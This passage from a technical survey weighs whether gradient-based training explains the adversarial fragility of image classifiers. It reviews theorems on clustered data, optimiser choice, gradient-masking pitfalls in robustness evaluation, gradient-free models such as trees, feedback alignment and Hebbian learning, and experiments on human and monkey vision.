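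Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small initial weights learns the distinction. With high probability, the weights of every unit belonging to cluster j come close to a multiple of that cluster's centre, μⱼ. The two-class version of the network is then almost perfectly accurate on new examples, even under perturbations of order √d. No classifier could tolerate perturbations larger than this by more than a constant factor, because the centres are only √(2d) apart. The hand-built robust networks needed carefully chosen biases to keep the clusters separate. This network has no biases, but the softmax keeps the clusters separate by giving the most weight to the largest output.

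Finer labels alone don't guarantee this result. Li and colleagues constructed a network that also names nearly every cluster correctly but is fragile:

fⱼ(x) = ReLU((μⱼ + the sum of all centres in the same class as j)·x)

At the centre of cluster j, this output is 2d, the other outputs for the same class are d, and those for the opposite class are 0. The correct output therefore exceeds the next highest by d, which is 3,072 at CIFAR-10's dimension, so the loss is practically zero. But each output responds to every cluster in its class, and an attacker can exploit all of them at once. With 100 clusters split evenly between the classes and negligible noise, a perturbation of about 0.19√d reaches the decision boundary. For the network with one centre per output, the distance to the boundary approaches 0.71√d as its outputs grow.

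Both networks fit the finer labels, and gradient descent finds the robust one. So its implicit bias favours robustness here, although it works against robustness when the same inputs have two labels.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on real images by training ResNet18 networks from scratch. The two-class task was to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and the first five classes from the other five on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on the two labels and another on all ten, then got a two-class answer from the second network by summing its outputs for each group and taking the difference. The network trained on ten labels kept a higher robust accuracy on both datasets as they increased the ℓ2 size of a PGD attack. They also cite two studies in which marking the parts of objects in training images made recognition systems substantially more robust.

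The improvement has limits. Most of the fragile CIFAR-10 networks in earlier experiments had learned all ten labels. If averaging made them fragile, it must happen within classes such as "dog", and preventing it would require labels for clusters that nobody has identified. Li and colleagues' experiments also measure robustness only with PGD, so some of the difference may reflect how well the attack worked.

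### Units that respond less to weak matches

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two coarse labels and changed the units instead. Their data consist of K subclasses with centres at right angles to each other, which is the same arrangement of clusters, rescaled so that each centre has length 1. In place of a ReLU unit with outgoing weight v, they use

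v · ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit, and with a larger p they call it a polynomial ReLU. For an input x of length 1, the new unit's output is the ReLU unit's output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. If x points the same way as w, both units produce the same output. If the cosine is 0.1, p = 3 makes the output 100 times smaller than the ReLU unit's.

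They compared two classifiers that such networks can represent. One sums the centres of each class and applies a single ReLU to each sum:

F(x) = ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x)

where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of the positive and negative centres. The other treats every subclass separately:

F⁽ᵖ⁾(x) = Σ₊ ReLU(μₖ·x)ᵖ − Σ₋ ReLU(μₖ·x)ᵖ

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the positive and negative subclasses. Both classify new examples accurately if the noise is small enough. But the critical radius, above which an attack nearly always succeeds on F, is 1/√K. For F⁽ᵖ⁾ with p of at least 2, attacks start to succeed only at √2/2, or about 0.71, however many subclasses there are. With 100 subclasses, the two radii are 0.1 and 0.71.

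The powers matter because they keep small changes from adding up to much. If half of the 100 subclasses belong to each class, an attacker can move an input at one centre by 0.1 towards each of the 50 opposing centres. This perturbation has length 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71. In F, the opposing responses add up to 50 × 0.1 = 5, which outweighs the response of 1 from the input's own centre. In F⁽³⁾, they add up to only 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. The attacker's best remaining option is to move straight towards one opposing centre, and the halfway point is √2/2 away.

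Comparing weight sizes suggests why training might produce the second classifier. With 50 subclasses per class, a network can give every centre a score of 1 on the correct side using either one averaged unit per class or one unit per subclass. The table shows the smallest possible sum of squared weights for each arrangement.

| Power p | One averaged unit per class | One unit per subclass |
|---|---|---|
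| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 28 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,414 | 200 |

The preference for small weights favours the fragile network when the units are ordinary ReLUs, but the robust one when they are polynomial ReLUs with p above 2. In both kinds of network, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, so the implicit bias may be much the same even though it favours a different network.

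In 2024, Min and Vidal proved how accurate and robust the two classifiers are, but they didn't prove that training reaches them. They conjectured that gradient flow from very small initial weights approaches F when p = 1 and F⁽ᵖ⁾ when p is between 3 and some upper limit. As partial support, they proved a result about early training, when the weights are still tiny and mainly change direction. If the training examples are exactly the subclass centres, a ReLU unit whose weights already point close to the average direction of its class stays close to that direction. With p of at least 3, a unit that starts further away doesn't get that close. In simulations with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks came close to F for p = 1 and to F⁽³⁾ for p = 3.

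Li and colleagues' averaging theorem later confirmed the conjecture for ordinary ReLU units in a similar setting. Min and Vidal (2025) then proved it for p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is a set of bell-shaped clusters. For a long stretch of training, the network stays close to F⁽ᵖ⁾ and withstands almost every perturbation up to a length just below √2/2. They also proved that no classifier can withstand perturbations of length √2/2 on these data. If the two classes have the same number of clusters, an attack of that length succeeds against any classifier on at least half of the inputs.

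The most accurate classifier for these clusters in effect picks the nearest centre, and it is also almost as robust as any classifier can be. Robustness does not require giving up accuracy here, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' model with an imperfect strong signal.

The 2025 proof assumes the squared loss, equally many examples per cluster, very little noise and small initial weights. It also assumes that, for every cluster, at least one unit starts with weights that point clearly closer to that cluster's centre than to any other centre in the same class. Random initial weights in many dimensions don't meet this condition, because they are almost at right angles to every centre. In Min and Vidal's experiments, gradient descent still reached the robust classifier from random weights.

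On data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal also tried a deeper ReLU network, a network with S-shaped tanh units, and a linear classifier. None became robust, whereas a network with p = 3 came close to the theoretical limit.

The 2024 experiments also included real images. When networks classified MNIST digits as odd or even, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks rose with p, and networks with p above 1 were slightly more accurate on ordinary digits. However, their units didn't learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer kept more of the distinct patterns within each class, since its responses varied in more directions. Larger values of p also helped in a network that classified photographs using features from an existing ResNet152. All the networks trained in these tests were shallow, so the results don't show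 whether the new units would make a deep image classifier robust if it were trained directly on pixels.

These results support the design claim insofar as it concerns the choice of units. They weaken the part that attributes the problem to the need for gradients, because gradient descent could train the more robust units. Goodfellow and colleagues were still partly right about a "fundamental tension", because units with a large p are hard to train. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random weight vector and an input is typically about 0.03, so the polynomial unit's initial response is about a thousandth of a ReLU's for p = 3, but only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it for p = 10. Min and Vidal warn that if p is too large, the gradient vanishes almost everywhere and training stalls. An optimiser that didn't depend on the gradient might be able to use higher powers, but they would add little on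 these data, because the proven radius is already √2/2 for p just above 2.

### A robust boundary that training approaches slowly

Gradient descent can also leave a network less robust than it could be by heading for the right solution too slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with two ReLU units,

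Φ(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

and two training points on a line, one at −1 with the label −1 and one at +1 with the label +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, which gives a robust radius of 1. With the exponential loss, both gradient flow and gradient descent approach this boundary once they have classified both points correctly.

The speed follows from the update rule. After a while, the first unit responds only to the point at +1 and the second only to the point at −1. Let s = w₁ + b₁ be the score of the point at +1. Each step raises w₁ and b₁ by (η/2)e⁻ˢ, so s rises by ηe⁻ˢ. The higher the score, the smaller the next step, and after t steps s is only about ln(ηt). The other unit behaves in the same way. The boundary lies at

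x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The denominator also grows like ln(ηt), while the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights. Unless that constant is zero, the distance from the best boundary shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

Suppose the biases start at zero and the weights at 3 and −1, which makes the constant 1. The boundary then starts at 0. Training first pushes it away, because the two units learn at different speeds, and then slowly brings it back. Getting within 0.01 of the best position with a step size of 0.05 would take more than 10⁴³ steps.

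Of 10,000 simulated runs from random weights, 2,368 learned to classify both points, and the constant was at least 1 in about a tenth of these. In most of the successful runs, the numerator took up to a few hundred thousand steps to settle.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, but it doesn't make the network very fragile. In the example above, the boundary is at most about 0.09 from its best position after a million steps, so the robust radius is at least about 0.91 out of a possible 1. They also proved a lower limit on the error after finite training, for a narrower range of initial weights, but at a million steps that limit is only about 0.01. The result explains why training might never reach the best possible boundary, but it doesn't explain why a barely visible perturbation would be enough to cross the boundary that training has reached.

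They argue that large networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow process could take place in a small part of the network. This is plausible but unproved. It is also unclear whether longer training would generally help. It helps in this example once the two units have reached the same speed, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' image classifiers became easier to fool when training continued after the loss had levelled off. In the clustered data, even the network that training approaches in the limit is fragile.

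The proof only weakly supports the selection claim. In this setting, gradient descent does not reach the most robust solution in any realistic training time, but it is not biased toward a fragile one in the limit.

### Changing the optimiser while keeping gradients

Other gradient-based optimisers can approach the largest margin much faster. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite proofs for two such methods on linear classifiers. The first divides the step size by the training loss, so that steps don't shrink as the loss falls, and its gap to the largest margin shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The second also rescales the weights during training, and its gap shrinks exponentially. Nobody has shown that these methods find equally robust solutions in networks with hidden layers. In those networks, larger steps may also overshoot and permanently switch off ReLU units.

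The choice of optimiser can affect which solution training reaches, as well as how quickly it gets there. Min and Vidal cite 2021 work by Faghri and colleagues as evidence that implicit bias can improve robustness in linear regression. For linear classifiers, how much it helps depends on the measure of perturbation size.

Consider a linear classifier without a bias and two training points, z with the label +1 and −z with the label −1, where z has one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1. At every step, the gradient of the loss points along −z. Starting from zero weights, three update rules then produce three different classifiers:

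- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its derivative, so the weights stay proportional to z.
- Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the derivative, so all 101 weights are equal.
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest derivative, so only the first weight ever differs from zero.

The table gives each classifier's robust radius at the training points under three measures. The ℓ1 size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values.

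| Update rule | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Sign descent | 11 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Coordinate descent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each rule finds the linear classifier that is most robust under one measure but not under the other two. Gradient descent is best under ℓ2, which agrees with the known result for linear classifiers, but its ℓ∞ radius is less than a fifth of the largest possible. If a study tests only one kind of perturbation, its ranking of the optimisers could therefore depend on which kind it tests.

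The comparison matters in practice because many engineers train networks with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its derivative. When the derivatives change slowly, Adam's steps are similar to those of sign descent. In that case, Adam would find a less robust classifier in this example than gradient descent would, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Smorodinsky and colleagues caution that robustness guarantees for gradient flow may not apply to adaptive methods such as Adam.

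For networks with hidden layers, the evidence is more mixed. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the simplest feature under each of several gradient-based optimisers. Min and Vidal found an advantage for polynomial ReLU units over ordinary ones both with SGD on artificial clusters and with Adam on MNIST. But those two experiments also differed in their data, initial weights and attacks, so comparing them reveals little about which optimiser gives the more robust network.

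In the linear example, changing only the optimiser can change the robust radius several-fold, which partly supports the selection claim. The example doesn't show that following gradients itself makes a classifier fragile, because coordinate descent also uses the parameter gradient and reaches the largest possible ℓ∞ radius.

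## What happens when gradient descent is replaced

A stricter test of the selection claim is to examine systems that learn without the parameter gradient. If gradient descent is necessary for adversarial examples, decision trees, networks with learning rules from neuroscience, and animal brains should resist small perturbations. Gradient masking makes this resistance hard to measure, because an unusual model's input gradient may not help an attacker find adversarial examples even when they exist.

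### When a failed attack proves little

Gradient masking can come from a trivial change. Suppose a network scores the correct class 10 points above the next highest, and someone multiplies all its scores by 100. The network's decisions stay the same on every input, so every robust radius does too. But softmax now gives the wrong classes probabilities of about e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero. The input gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged.

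In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. When a defence contained a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values, they ran that step normally but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

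A robustness evaluation is suspect if PGD does worse than a single-step attack, or if an attacker who knows the weights does worse than one who doesn't. It is also suspect if accuracy doesn't collapse when ε is large enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model then has to give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

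Researchers can also check for masking with attacks that don't use the target's gradient. In a transferred attack, they compute perturbations on an ordinary network and try them on the target. In a query-only attack, they repeatedly change the input and look only at the target's output. The Square attack, for example, works like this:

1. Choose a square patch of the picture at random.
2. Change the pixels in the patch within the permitted perturbation size.
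3. Ask the target for its class scores on the altered picture.
4. Keep the change if it raises the loss, and otherwise discard it.

Transfer attacks and random search both use less information about the network than PGD does. If either succeeds on many inputs where PGD fails, PGD's failure was not evidence of robustness. Failure of both attacks doesn't show robustness either, because a transferred perturbation may be specific to the network it came from, and a random search may stop too early. AutoAttack therefore combines gradient attacks with the Square attack, which uses random search.

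Another idea is to judge an attack by the path it takes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded each step of 20-step PGD attacks on small convolutional networks trained to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The table gives the networks' accuracy under PGD with three random restarts.

| Training | Ordinary images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
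| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

During the attacks, the average loss rose to similar levels in both adversarially trained networks (0.39 and 0.44). Durgule concluded that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is, because the last column shows a gap of 60 percentage points between the two. But these curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, so one would expect similar curves.

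Early in the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, yet their robust accuracies at the tested perturbation size differed by only about two points. The steadiness of the gradient is therefore a poor indicator of robustness, and examining the attack's path can't replace trying a different kind of attack.

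### Trees, neighbours and support vector machines

A decision tree classifies an input with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than a threshold. The usual training method doesn't use gradients. It adds one test at a time, choosing the one that best separates the classes among the training examples that reach that point. The finished tree also has no useful input gradient, because its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold.

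In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found another way to attack decision trees. They looked for a nearby branch that ended in a different label, then changed the input values needed to reach it. They also tested how well attacks transferred between five kinds of model on MNIST. Perturbations fooled the decision tree between 79% and 89% of the time, whichever kind of model they were designed for. Perturbations designed for a neural network fooled a support vector machine about 64% of the time, but a nearest-neighbour classifier only about 8% of the time.

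In the same year, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph published *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, which studies models that combine many decision trees. They expressed the search for the smallest successful perturbation as an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, so a solver could find the exact answer. This removes any doubt about whether the attack was strong enough. They concluded that random forests and boosted trees were both extremely easy to fool on a digit recognition task.

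These models differ in how far their training avoids gradients:

| Model | How it learns | Does it use gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Adds one threshold test at a time | No |
| Random forest | Combines trees grown on random samples of the data | No |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Adds trees that correct the current predictions | Yes, with respect to the predictions |
| Nearest neighbour | Stores the training examples | No |
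| Support vector machine | Finds the largest-margin boundary | Depends on the solver, but the best boundary doesn't |

Decision trees and random forests are clear examples of adversarial vulnerability without gradient descent. Many tree-training programs place a threshold halfway between two values in the training data. Neighbouring 8-bit pixel values are 1/255 of the brightness range apart, so a pixel in an image may be only 1/510 of that range from the threshold. Training selects thresholds by how well they separate the examples, not by how far the examples are from them.

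Some gradient-free methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, resist adversarial perturbations much better. Suppose the closest training example with a different label is at distance D from a training point x. A perturbation of x shorter than D/2 can't change its label, because the altered input is still less than D/2 from x and more than D/2 from every example with a different label. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius at both x and that closest example, because the balls around them would overlap.

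That guarantee covers only training points. A new picture may lie close to the boundary between two stored examples, and the nearest-neighbour rule was not robust on the outer of Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres. The transfer rate in Papernot and colleagues' tests may also be low partly because the rule works differently from the models used to generate the perturbations.

These results disprove the general claim that adversarial examples require gradient descent. They don't show whether gradient descent makes neural networks more fragile than they need to be, because a tree and a neural network can represent very different functions. Answering that question requires testing neural networks trained without gradient descent.

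### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carry signals forwards. If δₗ is the list of error signals for layer l, it computes

δₗ = φ′(yₗ) · Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁

where φ′(yₗ) is the slope of each unit and Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the next layer's weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains can do this, because forward and backward connections in the brain are physically separate. In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues proposed feedback alignment, which replaces the forward weights in this formula with a fixed random matrix:

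δₗ = φ′(yₗ) · Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁

The forward weights can still learn, because during training they tend to line up with the random feedback weights.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019) reported that, under attack on MNIST, a network trained with feedback alignment had an accuracy of 98%, compared with 0.03% for one trained with backpropagation. Both were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the attacks were FGSM and two multi-step variants.

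But the attacks on the feedback-alignment network used its random feedback weights to estimate the input gradient. An attacker could instead compute the true gradient with ordinary backpropagation through the forward weights.

The random weights are especially unhelpful at the last step of the attack, from the first hidden layer to the pixels. Training doesn't require sending a signal that far back because there are no weights below the pixels to update, so nothing makes the first layer's weights line up with the random matrix that the attack uses there.

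Two of Akrout's results suggest gradient masking. First, adversarial examples made against the backpropagation network fooled the feedback-alignment network, even though the attacker used another model's gradient. Second, the feedback-alignment network's accuracy stayed near 97% for every ε up to 1. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, no classifier could have a robust accuracy much above 10% once ε reached 0.5, so the attacks failed to find perturbations that must exist.

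On CIFAR-10, the feedback-alignment network did lose accuracy as ε grew, but more slowly than the backpropagation network. This evidence has the same weakness, because the attacks again used the random feedback weights.

*Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) provided a better test by adding query-only attacks. It compared ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation and with five alternatives. In one alternative, direct feedback alignment, each layer receives the output error through its own random matrix. Three others are sign-based rules, which give each feedback weight the same sign as the matching forward weight but a different size.

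| Training rule | Size of feedback weights | Test error with SGD | Test error with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Same as forward weights | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Sign-based, uniform | All equal | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Sign-based, redrawn | New random sizes after each update | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Sign-based, fixed | Fixed random sizes | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Feedback alignment | Random signs and sizes | 32.2% | 29.6% |
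| Direct feedback alignment | Random signs and sizes | 45.9% | 32.2% |

Under gradient attacks with ε up to 0.1, the networks trained with the two fully random methods lost little accuracy, while the others lost much more. Among the sign-based rules, those with random sizes, which make the gradients noisier, also appeared more robust than the uniform rule. An ε of 0.1 is about three times the standard size for CIFAR-10. At that standard size, the most robust network in the leaderboard figures above had an accuracy of 71%. It would be remarkable if a poorly performing network with no defence nearly matched that under much larger perturbations.

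The advantage disappeared under the Square attack, against which Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found that none of the alternative rules improved robustness. Feedback alignment and the sign-based rules did help against another query-only attack, which changes between one and five pixels by any amount. The alternatives may therefore offer some protection against changes to a few pixels, but the Square result suggests that their apparent resistance to small changes across the picture came from poor gradients. The query-only tests used just 500 images, so chance could shift a measured accuracy by about four percentage points and hide a small advantage.

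Feedback alignment also keeps part of gradient descent. It starts from the exact derivative of the loss at the output and uses the true slope of each unit's activation function. Akrout cites earlier measurements in which feedback alignment's updates were more than 80 degrees away from the true gradient in most layers of two large ResNets. At 80 degrees, a small step lowers the loss by about 17% as much as a gradient step of the same length.

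Some causes of fragility would remain even if the updates pointed in a very different direction than under gradient descent. With feedback alignment, each update to the first layer of a fully connected network still adds a combination of training inputs. The part of the random initial weights perpendicular to all the training inputs therefore stays unchanged, as it does under gradient descent in Melamed and colleagues' theorem.

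### Hebbian learning

Hebbian rules depart further from backpropagation. They change a connection according to the activity of the two units it joins, without sending an error signal back from the output. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, developed such a rule for a layer of competing units. Unit k first computes uₖ, the weighted sum of its inputs. A softmax then turns these sums into shares yₖ that add up to 1, so the units that match the input best get the largest shares. The weight from input i changes by

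Δwᵢₖ = η · yₖ · (xᵢ − uₖwᵢₖ)

The rule doesn't use labels. Its first term moves a unit's weights towards the inputs it matches, and its second stops the weights from growing without limit. In the researchers' model, the data come from several hidden sources, and each unit's weights settle in the direction of the average input from one source.

This could help with two of the problems in gradient-trained networks. On clustered data, weights that each follow a single cluster resemble those of the robust networks in the theorems, whereas gradient descent on two labels averages whole classes together. The second term also shrinks any random initial weights that the data don't support, as long as uₖ is positive. Neither argument proves that SoftHebb is robust on real images, where the clusters are less well defined.

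Moraitis and colleagues trained 2,000 units this way on MNIST and then added a linear classifier, which they trained with labels and Adam. The combined network classified 97.8% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 98.65% for a network with 2,000 hidden ReLU units trained entirely by backpropagation.

The PGD attacks used 200 steps and five random restarts. The backpropagation network's accuracy fell to about 50% at an ε of 16/255 and to zero by 64/255. SoftHebb's accuracy didn't fall to about 50% until ε reached 64/255, four times as large. SoftHebb was also more robust on Fashion-MNIST, although its accuracy on unperturbed images was lower (87.5% against 90.6%).

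The successful attacks on SoftHebb look different too. In one example, PGD turned a 4 into an image that a person would also read as a 0. If SoftHebb's gradients had been useless, the perturbation would probably have looked like noise, so this is some evidence against gradient masking. It isn't conclusive, because PGD could find such changes and still miss smaller ones that work. A transferred attack or the Square attack would be a useful check on the fourfold difference.

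In a control experiment, Moraitis and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in the backpropagation network with the same kind of softmax layer that SoftHebb uses. This network reached only 94.4% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits and was still less robust than SoftHebb, so the softmax alone doesn't explain the difference in robustness.

They also compared SoftHebb with two older methods that learn without labels, using 100 units each. K-means divides the data into groups and stores the centre of each group, while principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. With ReLU units and a trained classifier on top, k-means correctly classified 90.6% of ordinary MNIST digits and principal component analysis 82.7%, compared with 91.1% for SoftHebb. None of the three learned its features by backpropagation, but SoftHebb was the most robust, so avoiding backpropagation is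 not enough to produce its level of robustness.

SoftHebb differs from the backpropagation network it is compared with in its objective as well as its method of learning. SoftHebb fits a statistical model to the images, whereas the backpropagation network learns to separate ten labels. Moraitis and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that SoftHebb's final weights minimise the mismatch between that model and the data. Gradient descent on the same mismatch could in principle reach the same weights, which would make the network equally robust. Their results are the best evidence here that a different way of learning can make a neural network harder to fool, but they don't show that the change of optimiser caused the improvement.

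### Predictive coding added to trained networks

Predictive coding is a theory that higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones and correct themselves when the predictions are wrong. Researchers have used it to make image classifiers more robust, which might seem to test a biological alternative to gradient descent.

*Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) adds backward connections to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two classifiers already trained on ImageNet. It freezes the forward weights and trains the backward connections to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. When a network processes a picture, it updates each layer's activity several times by combining the forward signal, the feedback, the layer's previous activity and a correction that reduces the reconstruction error. The paper reports improved robustness to noise and adversarial attacks.

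Before the first of these updates, the new network gives exactly the same answers as the original. The forward weights come from ordinary training and never change, so any later improvement comes from the extra processing of each picture. The experiment therefore tests a new way of using a gradient-trained network rather than a replacement for gradient-based training. The correction step itself follows the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the layer's activity.

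In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) trained a separate predictive-coding network with local rules and used it to clean up images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. On MNIST, they collected adversarial examples that always fooled a fully connected classifier. After cleaning, the classifier labelled 81% of them correctly, and a convolutional network labelled 84% of its own adversarial examples correctly after the same treatment.

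But the attacks targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step would look for a perturbation that still worked after it, so these figures are weak evidence about the worst case for the combined system.

The same experiment included a small transfer test of a predictive-coding network, which didn't learn by backpropagation. The test used examples that fooled the fully connected classifier, made from images that the predictive-coding network had classified correctly. The network labelled about 70% of these examples correctly, so perturbations designed for another model made it fail on about 30%. However, it was much less accurate than the classifiers, with 74% on ordinary MNIST digits and only 23% on CIFAR-10 pictures, so random noise of the same size might have caused some of the same failures.

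Even a network trained entirely by predictive coding might still depend on gradients. Ganjidoost and Orchard point out that predictive coding can carry out backpropagation in a biologically plausible way. If its updates closely match the parameter gradient, using it instead of backpropagation would hardly change the weights.

### Human and monkey vision

People can't see the perturbation that makes GoogLeNet mistake a panda for a gibbon. Some researchers take this as a sign that the brain learns in a way that avoids adversarial examples. But nobody can compute the input gradient of a person's visual system, so experimenters have to design perturbations on artificial networks and hope they transfer. As with any failed transfer attack, a person's resistance doesn't rule out smaller perturbations that would work.

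In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool image classifiers also mislead people. They added a processing step that imitates the eye, then designed perturbations against several classifiers at once. People saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a patterned mask, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". They were less accurate with these perturbations than with the same perturbations turned upside down, so lower picture quality alone doesn't explain the effect.

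Pixels changed by up to 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The brief display also limited how much processing the brain could do. The experiment shows that human vision shares some sensitivities with artificial networks, but not that people are as easy to fool.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. This is a small bias in a forced choice, and people would still have named the object in the picture correctly.

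Perturbations from more robust networks have much larger effects on people. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared perturbations designed on ordinary networks with perturbations of similar size designed on adversarially trained ones. Those from ordinary networks hardly changed people's answers, but those from adversarially trained networks often made people report a different category, and the experimenters could steer them towards a category chosen in advance. People were nearly as sensitive to these perturbations as the adversarially trained networks were. Earlier experiments may therefore have underestimated human vulnerability because their perturbations came from networks that were poor models of human vision.

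Recordings from animals allow a more direct comparison. In *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues measured how much small image changes could alter the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. They reported that these neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. A monkey could still recognise objects more reliably than expected from the sensitivity of its individual neurons, because recognition can combine the responses of many neurons and take more time.

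These experiments suggest that primate vision is much more robust than an ordinary image classifier but not immune to small, deliberate changes. They can't show whether the difference comes from the learning rule, because brains also differ from image classifiers in structure, experience and evolutionary history.

It is also unclear whether brains avoid gradients. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) argues that brains can't send error signals back through the same connections, and cites extensive evidence for Hebbian-like changes. But feedback alignment and predictive coding show that a system could approximate the gradient without exact backpropagation. If brains do this, human robustness would count against the claim that gradient-based learning always produces extreme fragility. If they don't, human robustness would be compatible with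 that claim but wouldn't prove it.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would compare neural networks trained by gradient descent with networks trained without it, where both groups have the same architecture, data and accuracy on ordinary images. The test should use attacks that don't depend on gradients. The table shows how close the evidence comes to this test.

| Evidence | Same architecture | Similar ordinary accuracy | Training without gradients | Attack without gradients |
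|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-based feedback (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout) | Yes | Yes | No, it approximates them | Yes |
| SoftHebb and the softmax network (Moraitis and colleagues) | Yes | Within about 3 points | Hidden layer only | No |
| Human vision | No | No | Disputed | Transferred attacks only |

The sign-based networks come closest. With Adam, the uniform rule's error rate was only 0.6 percentage points above backpropagation's, and it gave no advantage against the Square attack. This is evidence that fragility doesn't depend on following the exact gradient, but it could still depend on following the gradient approximately, which all the sign-based rules do.

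Deeper SoftHebb networks would allow a stronger test. Journé and colleagues trained convolutional networks one layer at a time with Hebbian rules, then added a linear classifier. They also trained networks of the same size and layout by backpropagation, but with ReLU units because SoftHebb's activation function worked badly with backpropagation.

| Data | SoftHebb | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
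| MNIST | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| STL-10 | 76.2% | 74.5% |

Only a few of the photographs in STL-10 have labels. SoftHebb can also learn from the unlabelled ones, so the two networks in the STL-10 pair didn't learn from the same data. The MNIST pair is the best matched, and testing the CIFAR-10 pair would show whether any difference extends to photographs. Researchers could attack both networks in each pair with the Square attack and with perturbations transferred from several other models.

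That test would need another control, because networks with untrained hidden layers can be surprisingly accurate. On CIFAR-10, a network with one convolutional layer of random weights and a trained linear classifier reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for SoftHebb and 72.4% for backpropagation. If the random network were as easy to fool as the backpropagation network, the way the hidden layer learned would be unlikely to be the main cause of the vulnerability. The linear classifier also complicates the test, because gradient training could make it fragile even if the features beneath it were robust.

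The single-layer version of SoftHebb avoids this problem because it uses no loss gradient at any stage. Moraitis and colleagues labelled each of its 2,000 units with the digit for which it most often responded most strongly, instead of training a classifier. This version still classifies 96.3% of MNIST digits correctly. However, its objective differs from an ordinary classifier's, so it would also need to be compared with a network trained by gradient descent on SoftHebb's objective.

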